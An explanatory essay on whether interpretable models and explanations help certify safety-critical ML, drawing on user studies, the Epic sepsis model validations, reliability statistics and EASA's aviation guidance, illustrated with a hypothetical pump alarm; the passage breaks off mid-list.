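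The 62 participants each read 30 sets of rules for a robot team playing capture the flag. For each set, they had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some plan that obeyed them could lose, or no plan could obey them. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rule sets in the pool guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered "guaranteed" would have scored about 50%.

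Participants tended to approve rules whether or not they were safe. They were right more often than wrong when the rules guaranteed a win (by 0.82 standard deviations) and wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss (by 1.12 standard deviations), both large effects. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. They would then have accepted a region claim because a point claim was true. In certification, the same mistake would lead an assessor to approve an unsafe system.

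Translating the symbols into English or drawing the rules as a decision tree did not significantly change accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English version. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed such rules were interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people. The claim is still common. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) calls temporal logics "compact and interpretable", but users of its method only label example runs and answer questions in ordinary language, because non-experts find formulas difficult to write.

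Judging a single run is easier. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people decided whether one run obeyed a formula, and found higher accuracy. The comparison is rough because those participants had studied this kind of logic and chose between two answers instead of three. For the pump, the engineers could use a solver to answer the question about all possible runs and ask people to judge individual runs.

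### Spotting the model's mistakes

Someone can predict a model perfectly and still not notice that it is wrong. The pump engineers would have to test three abilities separately.

| Ability | Question to a participant | Correct answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | What will the alarm do at 118 °C and 3 mm/s? | The network |
| Spotting an error | Is that the right thing to do? | The pump |
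| Trusting appropriately | Will you follow the alarm or override it? | Whether the alarm is right this time |

An operator who always follows the alarm will accept the model's mistakes along with its correct outputs. This is over-reliance, and researchers can detect it only if their test includes cases where the model is wrong.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured prediction and error-spotting in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some of them saw its formula:

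price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Other participants saw the same model without its formula. Two more groups saw a version with eight inputs, one group with the formula and one without. Both models gave the same rounded price for typical apartments, so only the presentation differed.

People who saw the short formula best predicted the price the model would give, as the researchers had expected. People who saw the long formula did worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. Showing people a formula may therefore not help if it is too long.

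The researchers then showed an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula gives $1,516,000, which is far too high because it counts each bathroom at full value even in a very small home. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this kind of mistake less than people who couldn't, which is the opposite of what most supporters of readable models would expect. The effect was small, with seeing the formula accounting for about 1% of the variation in people's answers in the first experiment and 3% in the second.

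Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, the difference between the groups disappeared. It was also absent in the experiment where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. The pump engineers could try making the control panel flag unusual readings and asking operators for their own judgement before showing them the alarm's output.

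The researchers had found the odd apartments by reading the formula themselves. They saw the large value for each bathroom and worked out where it would make the model fail. Reading a model can therefore help an assessor search for failures in advance, even if it doesn't help an operator who handles one case after another.

### Clinicians and biased models

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether professionals would use explanations to notice a faulty model. Clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states saw a series of AI diagnoses, and a randomly chosen group also saw explanations (PSNet, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2024). The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of three diseases was to be the cause (Physician's Weekly, 2023). Two cases had no AI predictions, so that the researchers could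 measure how accurate the clinicians were by themselves.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and explanations did not prevent this drop.

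The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations had even revealed the fault, by showing that the model was using irrelevant information such as low bone density in patients over 80. The people who saw the husky maps were in a similar position to the clinicians, yet they did benefit. One likely reason is that they studied 15 examples with no task except working out how the network behaved, whereas the clinicians had a patient to diagnose.

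A regulator who accepts explanations as protection against a biased model therefore needs evidence that users will notice the bias, not just that the explanation contains the information they would need to notice it.

### When explanations improve decisions

Reviews and reanalyses from 2025 also report mixed results. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which people and AI together did better than the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve performance compared with showing only the model's confidence. It also cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance.

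*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests a reason for some of this inconsistency. It reanalysed two experiments and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive text but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations contained little useful information that people didn't already have. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, to find out what information they lack. If the pump's operators already know that vibration above 11 is dangerous, an explanation that repeats this will not improve their decisions.

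Experts may also get most of the benefit from the prediction itself. A review of clinical studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

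*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that some readers of radiology reports changed from a wrong answer to the right one after seeing the explanation of an incorrect AI prediction. The explanation seems to have made them reconsider their reasoning. This is evidence that explanations don't always increase over-reliance.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a favourable result, but its experiment included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a test, anything that persuades people to follow the advice will improve accuracy, including a misleading explanation. The pump engineers would make the same error if they tested operators only on correct alarms.

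### Why confidence is poor evidence

Participants' own reports of whether they understand the model are unreliable, though collecting them would take much less effort than testing. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

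People's ratings of explanations also do not reliably indicate whether the explanations help them predict the model. On the seven-point scale that Hase and Bansal used, an increase from 4 to 5 for film reviews was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the accuracy of people's predictions. People gave the combined explanation some of the highest ratings, although it did not clearly help them.

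People may also say they trust one model more than another without following it more closely. In the first apartment experiment, participants reported slightly more confidence in the short visible formula than in the hidden model with eight inputs, but they followed both equally closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence disappeared.

A model's size can affect people's impressions of it and their performance differently. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes earlier studies in which people answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently with larger models, and another study in which people judged larger models easier to interpret.

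An assessor's signed statement that the pump's rule is clear is therefore weak evidence in a safety case. A record comparing the assessor's predictions on 40 unseen readings with the network's actual outputs would be much stronger.

### Lay participants and trained operators

Many of these experiments recruited people online, paid them a few dollars and gave them a few minutes of instruction. Trained operators might do better, because they know the equipment, practise for longer and face serious consequences if they are wrong. But some of the experiments also made the task easier than real work. Lage and colleagues excluded more than half of their recruits, mostly for failing the practice questions, and their participants did not have to monitor equipment while reading the rules.

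Expertise helps only to a limited extent. Siu and colleagues found that people who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28 and experts' scores varied considerably. They also cite earlier research on another formal language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read the formulas but not interpret them correctly. The biased model in Jabbour's study misled clinicians despite their medical training.

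Experts may have practised a different skill. Siu and colleagues point out that specialists in formal methods spend more time writing rules than looking for ways the rules could fail. They suggest borrowing training methods from auditors, quality inspectors and lawyers, whose work involves finding violations. The pump's assessors could practise on rules with known faults, such as the original points score that failed to trip cold pumps.

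Experiments with lay people can show which questions are difficult and which mistakes are common, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate of a particular group of trained operators. For that, the engineers would have to test the pump's own operators with the real control panel and their normal workload, and include some wrong outputs. Even then, an afternoon's test would not show how carefully operators check the alarm after it has been right for six months.

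## Estimating how often the model will fail in service

The number of overloads the pump alarm will miss next year depends on the readings the pumps will produce and on which of those will come from real overloads. A description of the model contains neither, so even an assessor who can predict the alarm's every output doesn't know the number. Engineers have to estimate the miss rate from records, which can support only strictly limited conclusions.

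### What a clean test record supports

If the alarm misses a share p of real overloads, the chance that it catches all of n independent, representative overloads is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

An alarm that misses at least 1 in 1,000 overloads has less than a 5% chance of catching 2,995 in a row. Engineers whose alarm has done so can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. The confidence level describes the test, which an alarm with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 or more would fail at least 95% of the time. For any other small miss rate p, the number of tests needed is about 3/p.

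Even a good alarm may fail this test. An alarm that misses 1 in 2,000 overloads, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of catching all 2,995, and one that misses 1 in 10,000 has a 74% chance. The engineers could decide in advance to allow one miss, but they would then need about 4,740 overloads. If they retrain the network after a miss, they have to start again with new overloads, because the old ones have influenced it.

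The tests are independent only if each overload counts once. An overload that lasts ten minutes may produce 600 readings, but an alarm that misses the first reading will probably miss most of the others. The tests are representative only if they contain the same mix of overloads as service. Suppose the alarm misses 1 in 2,000 overloads in warm rooms and 1 in 100 in cold ones. If 2% of overloads happen in the cold, the alarm misses about 1 in 1,450 overall and meets the limit. If the company installs more pumps outdoors and that share rises to 20%, the same alarm misses about 1 in 420.

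A proof can reduce the amount of testing. Suppose 90% of real overloads have a vibration above 11, where a solver has proved that the alarm always trips. All the misses must then come from the other 10%, so to show that the alarm misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 overloads overall, the engineers only need to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those, which takes 299 tests. This reduces testing if the engineers can produce low-vibration overloads on a test rig and are sure of the 90%. Waiting for overloads in service doesn't reduce the number needed, because it would take about 2,990 overloads of all kinds to get 299 with low vibration.

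### One failure in a billion hours

Safety-critical functions on an aircraft, such as flight control, may need a failure rate below one per billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or 342,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it takes 34 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways around this problem for ordinary software. One is to test faster than real time, which works for a program that receives few inputs. If a program got one input a day and a tester could check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission would be 1.3 years. At ten inputs a second, it would be over a million years. A computer can run the pump's network on a million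 readings a second, but the engineers don't have a million real overloads to test it on, and someone has to decide whether each output is correct.

Another idea is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The method is even less suited to learned models, because retraining a network to correct one error can introduce others.

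Engineers can also install three programs and use the majority output. If each fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two fail together about three times in a trillion runs. With one run per second, that gives a failure probability of about one in 100 million per hour. If the failures are not independent, the probability could be as high as about 1%. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment that ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Three networks trained on the same pump records would probably also be weak on the same cases, such as a hot pump with little vibration.

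Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly note in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that developers of the most critical software usually don't rigorously demonstrate that it meets its numerical requirement. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that such reliability is difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

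A proof avoids the limit because it doesn't rely on counting tests, but it covers only the property that someone wrote down.

### The Epic sepsis score

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, released a model that gives hospital patients a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a penalised logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of inputs, like the pump's points score. Epic did not publish the formula.

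Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, where 0.5 means guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model triggered alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis.

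Much of the difference came from what each side counted as correct. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, says Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that matters less to hospitals and patients.

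The timing of the predictions matters just as much. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the same score in three ways on 77,582 hospital stays. They counted a patient as flagged if the score reached 6, the hospital's alert threshold.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
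|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. In about 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered treatment or a related test before the patient met the criteria. A score that rises after such an order looks accurate, but it alerts doctors to something they already suspect. Part of the drop may also occur because less information is available early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing patients with similar amounts of data.

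The definition of sepsis remains disputed. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the current international definition. A model that perfectly identified the onset of Sepsis-3 would therefore still alert many of these clinicians too late.

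### What the formula would have shown

Before any hospital installed the model, an assessor with access to the formula could have seen that it used antibiotics as an input and checked how much an order for them raised the score. This would have been a strong warning that the model might be detecting doctors' suspicions. Researchers found a similar pattern, involving asthma, by reading the pneumonia model. The assessor could also have calculated the score for any patient.

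But an assessor could not have worked out the AUC of 0.63 from the formula, because that figure depends on who comes to the hospital, how quickly its doctors act and how researchers define sepsis. The assessor would also have needed the developer's records to learn that the training labels came from billing codes.

The first version used the same weights at every hospital, but its performance varied widely between them. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The score did worse where sepsis, cancer and other existing illnesses were more common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external studies of the first version. Someone who knew every weight could still have been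 unable to predict where in that range the AUC at a particular hospital would fall.

A model with a low AUC may still produce useful alerts. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports a study in which patients whose doctors received the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. That study measured the effect of the whole system, including the doctors' response, which an AUC doesn't measure.

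### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, which are much harder to read than a weighted sum, and developers can tune it on each hospital's own records. It predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, which Epic says did not exist when it developed the first model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version of Epic's model on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians appeared to recognise sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Epic changed the target and the training data at the same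 time as the type of model, so the study doesn't show that the less readable type caused the improvement.

The error rate still varies between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to send alerts at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. The model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share caught there from 60% to about 42%.

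Using a model can also change the data that people later use to judge it. Wong and colleagues point out that an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which researchers use to help identify Sepsis-3 in the records. Some alerts could therefore be counted as correct because of the orders they prompted. Similarly, once the pump's alarm has stopped a pump, nobody can observe whether the seal would have burst, so the engineers need another way to decide which trips were necessary.

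As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version and that more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Equally accurate models under new conditions

The sepsis score gave different results in different hospitals even though its weights were the same. Retraining adds another source of uncertainty. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained groups of networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Networks in the same group did almost equally well on ordinary test data but could differ much more under new conditions. For example, the accuracy of networks that detected eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

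These networks perform about the same on the usual test, so developers need a separate test for each change they expect, such as a new camera. For the pump, developers could run candidate networks on readings taken with one failed thermometer, with a new type of liquid or in a cold room. The two scores with different weights for the pump's thermometers agreed on every training record but would disagree as soon as one thermometer failed.

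If a model is readable, the engineers can look for such differences by comparing the weights, without collecting data. They still have to think of the change themselves, because the formula doesn't show, for example, that the company will buy a different pump in three years.

### Checks while the model runs

Engineers can also add checks that detect new conditions during operation. The simplest, which the pump already needs, stops the pump when a reading leaves the operational design domain. A reading inside the domain can still be unlike anything in the training data, so a second check could measure the distance from each reading to the nearest training record and raise a warning when that distance is large.

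Neither check detects a change that leaves the readings looking normal. If the factory switches to a thinner liquid and seals start to burst at a lower vibration, every reading may still be close to the training data even though the correct output has changed. Engineers would discover this only by inspecting pumps and comparing the results with the alarm's record. Aviation regulators also expect monitoring in operation.

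Conformal prediction uses past cases to set a threshold with a known error rate. Engineers collect the network's scores for n overloads that played no part in training, and trip the pump at any score equal to or above the k-th lowest. The chance of missing the next overload is then at most

k/(n + 1).

With 999 overloads and k = 1, this is 1 in 1,000 however poor the network is, but a poor network needs a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms.

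The guarantee is weaker than the earlier test's, which is why it needs only a third as many overloads. It holds on average over all the sets of 999 overloads that the engineers might have collected. For the set they have, the chance that the alarm's true miss rate is above 1 in 1,000 can be as high as 37%. To reduce this to 5%, they need 2,995 overloads, as before.

Conformal prediction also assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If overloads in winter differ from those in summer, a threshold set in summer may be wrong by January. Shakhovska and colleagues saw this kind of failure in their Telegram test, where coverage fell over five months as the news changed. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to overloads as a whole, so the alarm could miss most overloads of a rare type.

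A common design keeps a simple, fully verified controller in reserve and hands control to it when a check fails. For the pump, this controller could be a rule that stops the pump above 11 mm/s or 110 °C. The design works well if a safe action exists, as it usually does for a pump, which can be stopped. An aircraft can't stop in the air.

The engineers can multiply the two failure rates only if the network's misses and the rule's misses are independent. In that case, if the network misses 1 in 1,000 overloads and the rule misses 1 in 100, together they would miss 1 in 100,000. But if every overload that the network misses has low vibration and a moderate temperature, the rule will miss it too, and the combined rate stays at 1 in 1,000. Engineers who can read the rule know exactly which readings it doesn't cover, so they can concentrate their tests of the network on those readings.

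### Certification by sampling

Levy and Perl propose that regulators certify models by statistical sampling, without looking inside them. Under their April 2026 framework, an authority publicly sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of input disturbances that the model must tolerate. The developer then shows that the model stays within the failure limit.

For a braking system that detects pedestrians, the test would work as follows:

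1. Choose random images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Create many altered versions of each image, for example with glare or scratches on the lens.
3. Record the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each version.
4. Check whether these values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and transform them if they don't.
5. Use the curve to calculate the probability that a wrong answer becomes confident enough to cause a failure.
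6. Average over the images and add a margin for sampling error.

Because the limit is public, developers can't adjust it after seeing the results, and anyone can repeat the test on a new version of the model. Levy and Perl also report that the sampling method came within 1% of exact failure probabilities on ACAS Xu networks, in under 16 minutes.

However, they use a limit of one failure in a billion hours for the braking system, and agreement within 1% is no evidence at that scale. On a bell curve, a probability of one in a billion corresponds to a value about six standard deviations from the average. A sample of 1,000 rarely contains a value more than four standard deviations away, so the result depends on assuming that the values still follow the curve where there is no data. Butler and Finelli warned against this kind of extrapolation. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a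 narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the method gives no valid certificate if the values don't follow the bell curve.

The margin for sampling error is also impractical. Levy and Perl propose Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of samples as

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²),

where t is the margin and α is the accepted chance of error. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million runs per second, that takes 73,000 years. The simple count of tests without a failure needs only 4.6 billion runs, or just over an hour at the same speed. A small model could pass that test, but it would establish a rate per simulated image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the permitted rate per image could be tens of thousands of times lower.

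The test also starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, so it does not count pedestrians the network misses in the original image. The result therefore measures resistance to disturbances and omits part of the failure rate in service. Levy and Perl describe the braking case as a proof of concept and report no measurements from it. They exclude unfamiliar inputs and leave explainability to other rules.

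### Whether testing makes explanation unnecessary

Some critics of explanation would accept that division of labour and drop the explainability rules. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) argues that doctors already rely on treatments they can't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience showed that it was effective. He thinks patients benefit more from careful evidence that a model is accurate for a particular use than from an explanation, especially if requiring an explanation means accepting a less accurate model.

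Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) criticise the explanations themselves in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. As with the fox photographs, a heat map may show which part of an X-ray influenced the output but not whether the network responded to a sign of disease there. They recommend validating models thoroughly instead of relying on explanations for individual patients, but accept that explanations can help developers and auditors find faults.

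The comparison with aspirin is weaker for models whose accuracy depends on local clinical practice. Aspirin works in much the same way in every hospital. The sepsis score depended partly on when doctors ordered antibiotics, so good results in one hospital were poor evidence that it would work in another. London's requirement of evidence for a particular use could deal with this, but only if each hospital validated the model itself and repeated the validation as its practices changed.

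A more serious problem is that the test data may share a fault with the training data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. As in many studies at the time, the images with and without the disease came from different sources. The networks did extremely well on new images from the same sources and much worse on images from other hospitals.

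The researchers used attribution maps to find out why. Besides the lungs, the maps highlighted the edges of the images and the letters that hospital staff add to mark the patient's left or right side. These features differed between the sources, so they indicated where an image came from and therefore whether it was likely to show COVID-19. The researchers also trained a second type of network to turn negative images into positive ones, and it changed the same markers. They then swapped markers between images, which altered the first networks' outputs. This step matters because the maps alone could have been wrong.

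Testing on images from other hospitals exposed the failure without anyone having to explain the network, but it didn't identify the cause, so the developers wouldn't have known what to correct. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a shortcut may keep working in a new hospital. If two hospitals both use a portable X-ray machine for their sickest patients, a network that recognises the machine will pass the external test, then fail when one of the hospitals buys new equipment.

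Explanations are therefore most useful for finding faults that every available test set shares, if someone can recognise the fault when they see it. With images, this search is never complete because each map covers only one image and may omit the shortcut. With a weighted sum like the first sepsis score, an assessor could have checked whether every input described the patient or the doctor's response.

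## What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers of learned models to provide both test results and explanations. It set out the details in March 2024 in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, a guidance document for machine learning in aviation. The document isn't law, but companies can use it to prepare for approval until binding rules exist, and EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects.

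A version of the pump alarm for an aircraft's hydraulic pump can illustrate the guidance. A small network would read the pump's temperature and vibration and use a warning light to advise the pilot to shut the pump down.

### AI levels and criticality

EASA classifies applications by how much authority the system has. This level of authority determines what kind of explanation operators such as pilots and air traffic controllers need.

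| Level | Who decides and acts | What explanations the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The operator, with better information | None beyond existing design rules |
| 1B | The operator, with advice from the system | Enough to judge the advice |
| 2A | The system does tasks assigned in advance, under the operator's oversight | Enough to cooperate with it |
| 2B | The operator and the system share the work and can redivide it | Enough to agree on a common plan |
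| 3A | The system, unless the operator steps in | Enough to know when to override it |
| 3B | The system alone | None, because there is no operator |

Issue 02 sets objectives only for levels 1 and 2. The hydraulic alarm is level 1B because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. If the alarm shut down the pump by itself and the pilot could override it, it would be level 2.

Aviation engineers rate criticality on a separate scale, giving each part of a system a development assurance level from A to E. Level A is for parts whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA will initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, only at level C or below. It has no agreed way for developers to show that they meet some of the objectives at higher levels. Unsupervised learning, which uses data without known answers, is limited to level D or below.

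Engineers also can't lower the level of an item inside the learned part of the system. For example, if they put a simple backup rule in the same part as the alarm's network, the network would keep its original level.

If the hydraulic alarm needed level A or B, EASA would therefore not accept the network, however well someone could explain it. As worded, the limit also applies to a short decision tree learned from data, even though its readability would make it easier to assess. EASA notes that aviation's high standards are pushing some companies back towards knowledge-based AI, which uses rules and facts instead of learning from data.

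### Learning assurance comes first

Under EASA's definition, learning assurance has to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements and copes with new data. The steps come from two joint projects between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe them as a W-shaped process:

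1. Engineers write requirements for the system and for the model.
2. They collect and label data, and keep some aside for testing.
3. They decide which types of model to try and how to compare them, then train the candidates and choose one.
4. They evaluate the chosen model on the test data.
5. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. They verify the converted model, including its accuracy, running time and memory use.
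7. They check independently that the data met the requirements and that everyone used the data correctly.
8. They verify that the whole system meets its requirements.

Conventional development follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through testing. The W has an extra dip because developers verify the model once after training and again after converting it to fit on a chip, which can change its outputs. Cima and colleagues also warn that evaluating several models on the same test data can invalidate the results unless developers carefully control this reuse.

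EASA makes learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability, which it calls "impractical" without confidence in how the model performs. This is sensible for pilots, who gain little from a clear explanation of unreliable advice. The order can't be so strict for developers, because explanations can reveal faults that the training and test data share, such as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records. EASA allows for this by also expecting explanations to support learning assurance.

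It also accepts that the W-shaped process may not make a neural network transparent enough. If developers can't fully meet the objectives, they have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

### Explanations for two audiences

EASA distinguishes operational explainability, which is for operators, from development and post-operations explainability, which is for everyone else who works with the system, including developers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators.

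| | Developers, authorities and investigators | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Why they need explanations | To connect inputs with outputs, find the model's limits and biases, support certification and investigate accidents | To build trust, anticipate what the system will do and understand its decisions |
| How much detail they need | A detailed account of how the system works inside | Only what is useful for the task |
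| What determines the requirements | Mainly criticality | Mainly the AI level |

A pilot needs to predict what the alarm will do during this flight, which usually requires a point claim. An assessor needs to predict where in the range of readings the alarm performs badly, which requires a region claim.

The split also means that a system without an operator still needs explanations. EASA expects development and post-operations explainability to be necessary at all three levels, even with nobody on board.

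### Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09

The first nine explainability objectives concern developers, authorities and investigators. The last column shows how the company seeking approval, which EASA calls the applicant, might meet each objective for the hydraulic alarm.

| Objective | What the applicant does | For the hydraulic alarm |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | Lists who needs explanations, apart from operators, and their roles and expertise | Engineers, EASA's assessors, maintenance staff and investigators |
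| EXP-02 | States why each of them needs explanations | Assessors must be able to find any vibration above 11 that gives no warning |
| EXP-03 | Documents methods that meet those needs | A rule extracted from the network, and a proof that the network follows it |
| EXP-04 | Makes the system indicate its confidence in each output | "Warning, 93%" |
| EXP-05 | Monitors whether inputs stay within the operational design domain | Flag a reading of 130 °C |
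| EXP-06 | Monitors whether outputs stay within performance limits | Flag an unusually high rate of warnings |
| EXP-07 | Monitors whether confidence stays at the specified level | Flag any output below 80% |
| EXP-08 | Includes the results of this monitoring in the recorded data | Store each flag and its time |
| EXP-09 | Provides a way to record and retrieve data that explains the system's behaviour afterwards | Store the readings, the outputs and what the pilot did |

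For EXP-02, EASA says the explanations should at least strengthen the link between input and output, help detect remaining bias and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviours. The last is the most demanding. If that claim means the alarm never fails to warn of vibration above 11, it covers a whole region of inputs, and explanations of single outputs can't establish it.

EXP-03 covers explanations of the whole model and of single outputs. For the whole model, EASA's examples include pictures of what a vision network's filters respond to and images that activate its neurons most strongly. For single outputs, they include saliency maps and local approximations such as those LIME produces. EASA calls the list "illustrative" because it mainly suits vision networks, and expects research to produce better methods.

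The list is of little help for a network with two inputs. The applicant would do better to read the model, run it on every possible input or use a solver. The experiments on attributions also show why naming a method isn't enough. An assessor should ask how the applicant knows the chosen method is faithful to this network, but none of the nine objectives specifies a test of fidelity.

EASA is more explicit about another kind of approximation, a model trained to replace a slow physics simulation, for example of an aircraft's structure. The applicant must record how accurate the simulation is and deal with the extra uncertainty, because the learned model is "another step away from reality". A rule extracted from the alarm's network is also an approximation, so a similar requirement would make sense for it.

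EXP-04 to EXP-09 concern confidence, monitoring and recording. A developer could meet these six objectives with a model that nobody understands. They are still useful for safety, and meeting some of them can reveal that an explanation no longer applies.

### Monitoring and recording

A confidence figure is useful only if it matches how often the system is right. If the hydraulic alarm gives 200 warnings at 90% confidence, about 180 should be correct. Even then, the figure may be wrong for unusual cases, such as hot pumps with little vibration.

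EXP-05 requires the system to monitor both the range and the distribution of its inputs. A simple limit detects a reading of 130 °C, which is outside the alarm's range. Readings of 115 °C are inside the range, but if they made up 1% of the training data and make up 30% of this month's readings, the distribution has changed.

EASA gives three reasons for recording data:

- The airline checks that its crews are using the system safely.
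- The developer looks for unexpected behaviour and changes in the inputs.
- Investigators reconstruct what happened before an accident or serious incident.

The records must show the order of inputs and outputs. Accident records must also show how the system and the operator interacted, which may require recording voices or actions at a workstation. On an aircraft, the memory that stores accident data must survive a crash. EASA intends the accident data for official safety investigations, which aim to prevent further accidents, not to establish who was responsible.

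A small model with fixed parameters makes part of an investigation easy. If the alarm records temperature and vibration twice a second during a ten-hour flight, investigators have 72,000 pairs of readings. They can run the same network on all the pairs in moments and reproduce every output. They could then change one reading and see whether the warning would have appeared, which gives them a reliable counterfactual explanation. They still need other evidence to find out whether the readings were correct and why the pilot acted as they did.

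### Explanations for pilots and controllers

Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-19 cover operators. EASA proposes five attributes that a developer can use to design and assess their explanations:

- **Understandability:** the explanation is clear, unambiguous and suited to the operator's task.
- **Relevance:** it helps the operator judge whether the system's decision is appropriate.
- **Level of abstraction:** it has the right amount of detail.
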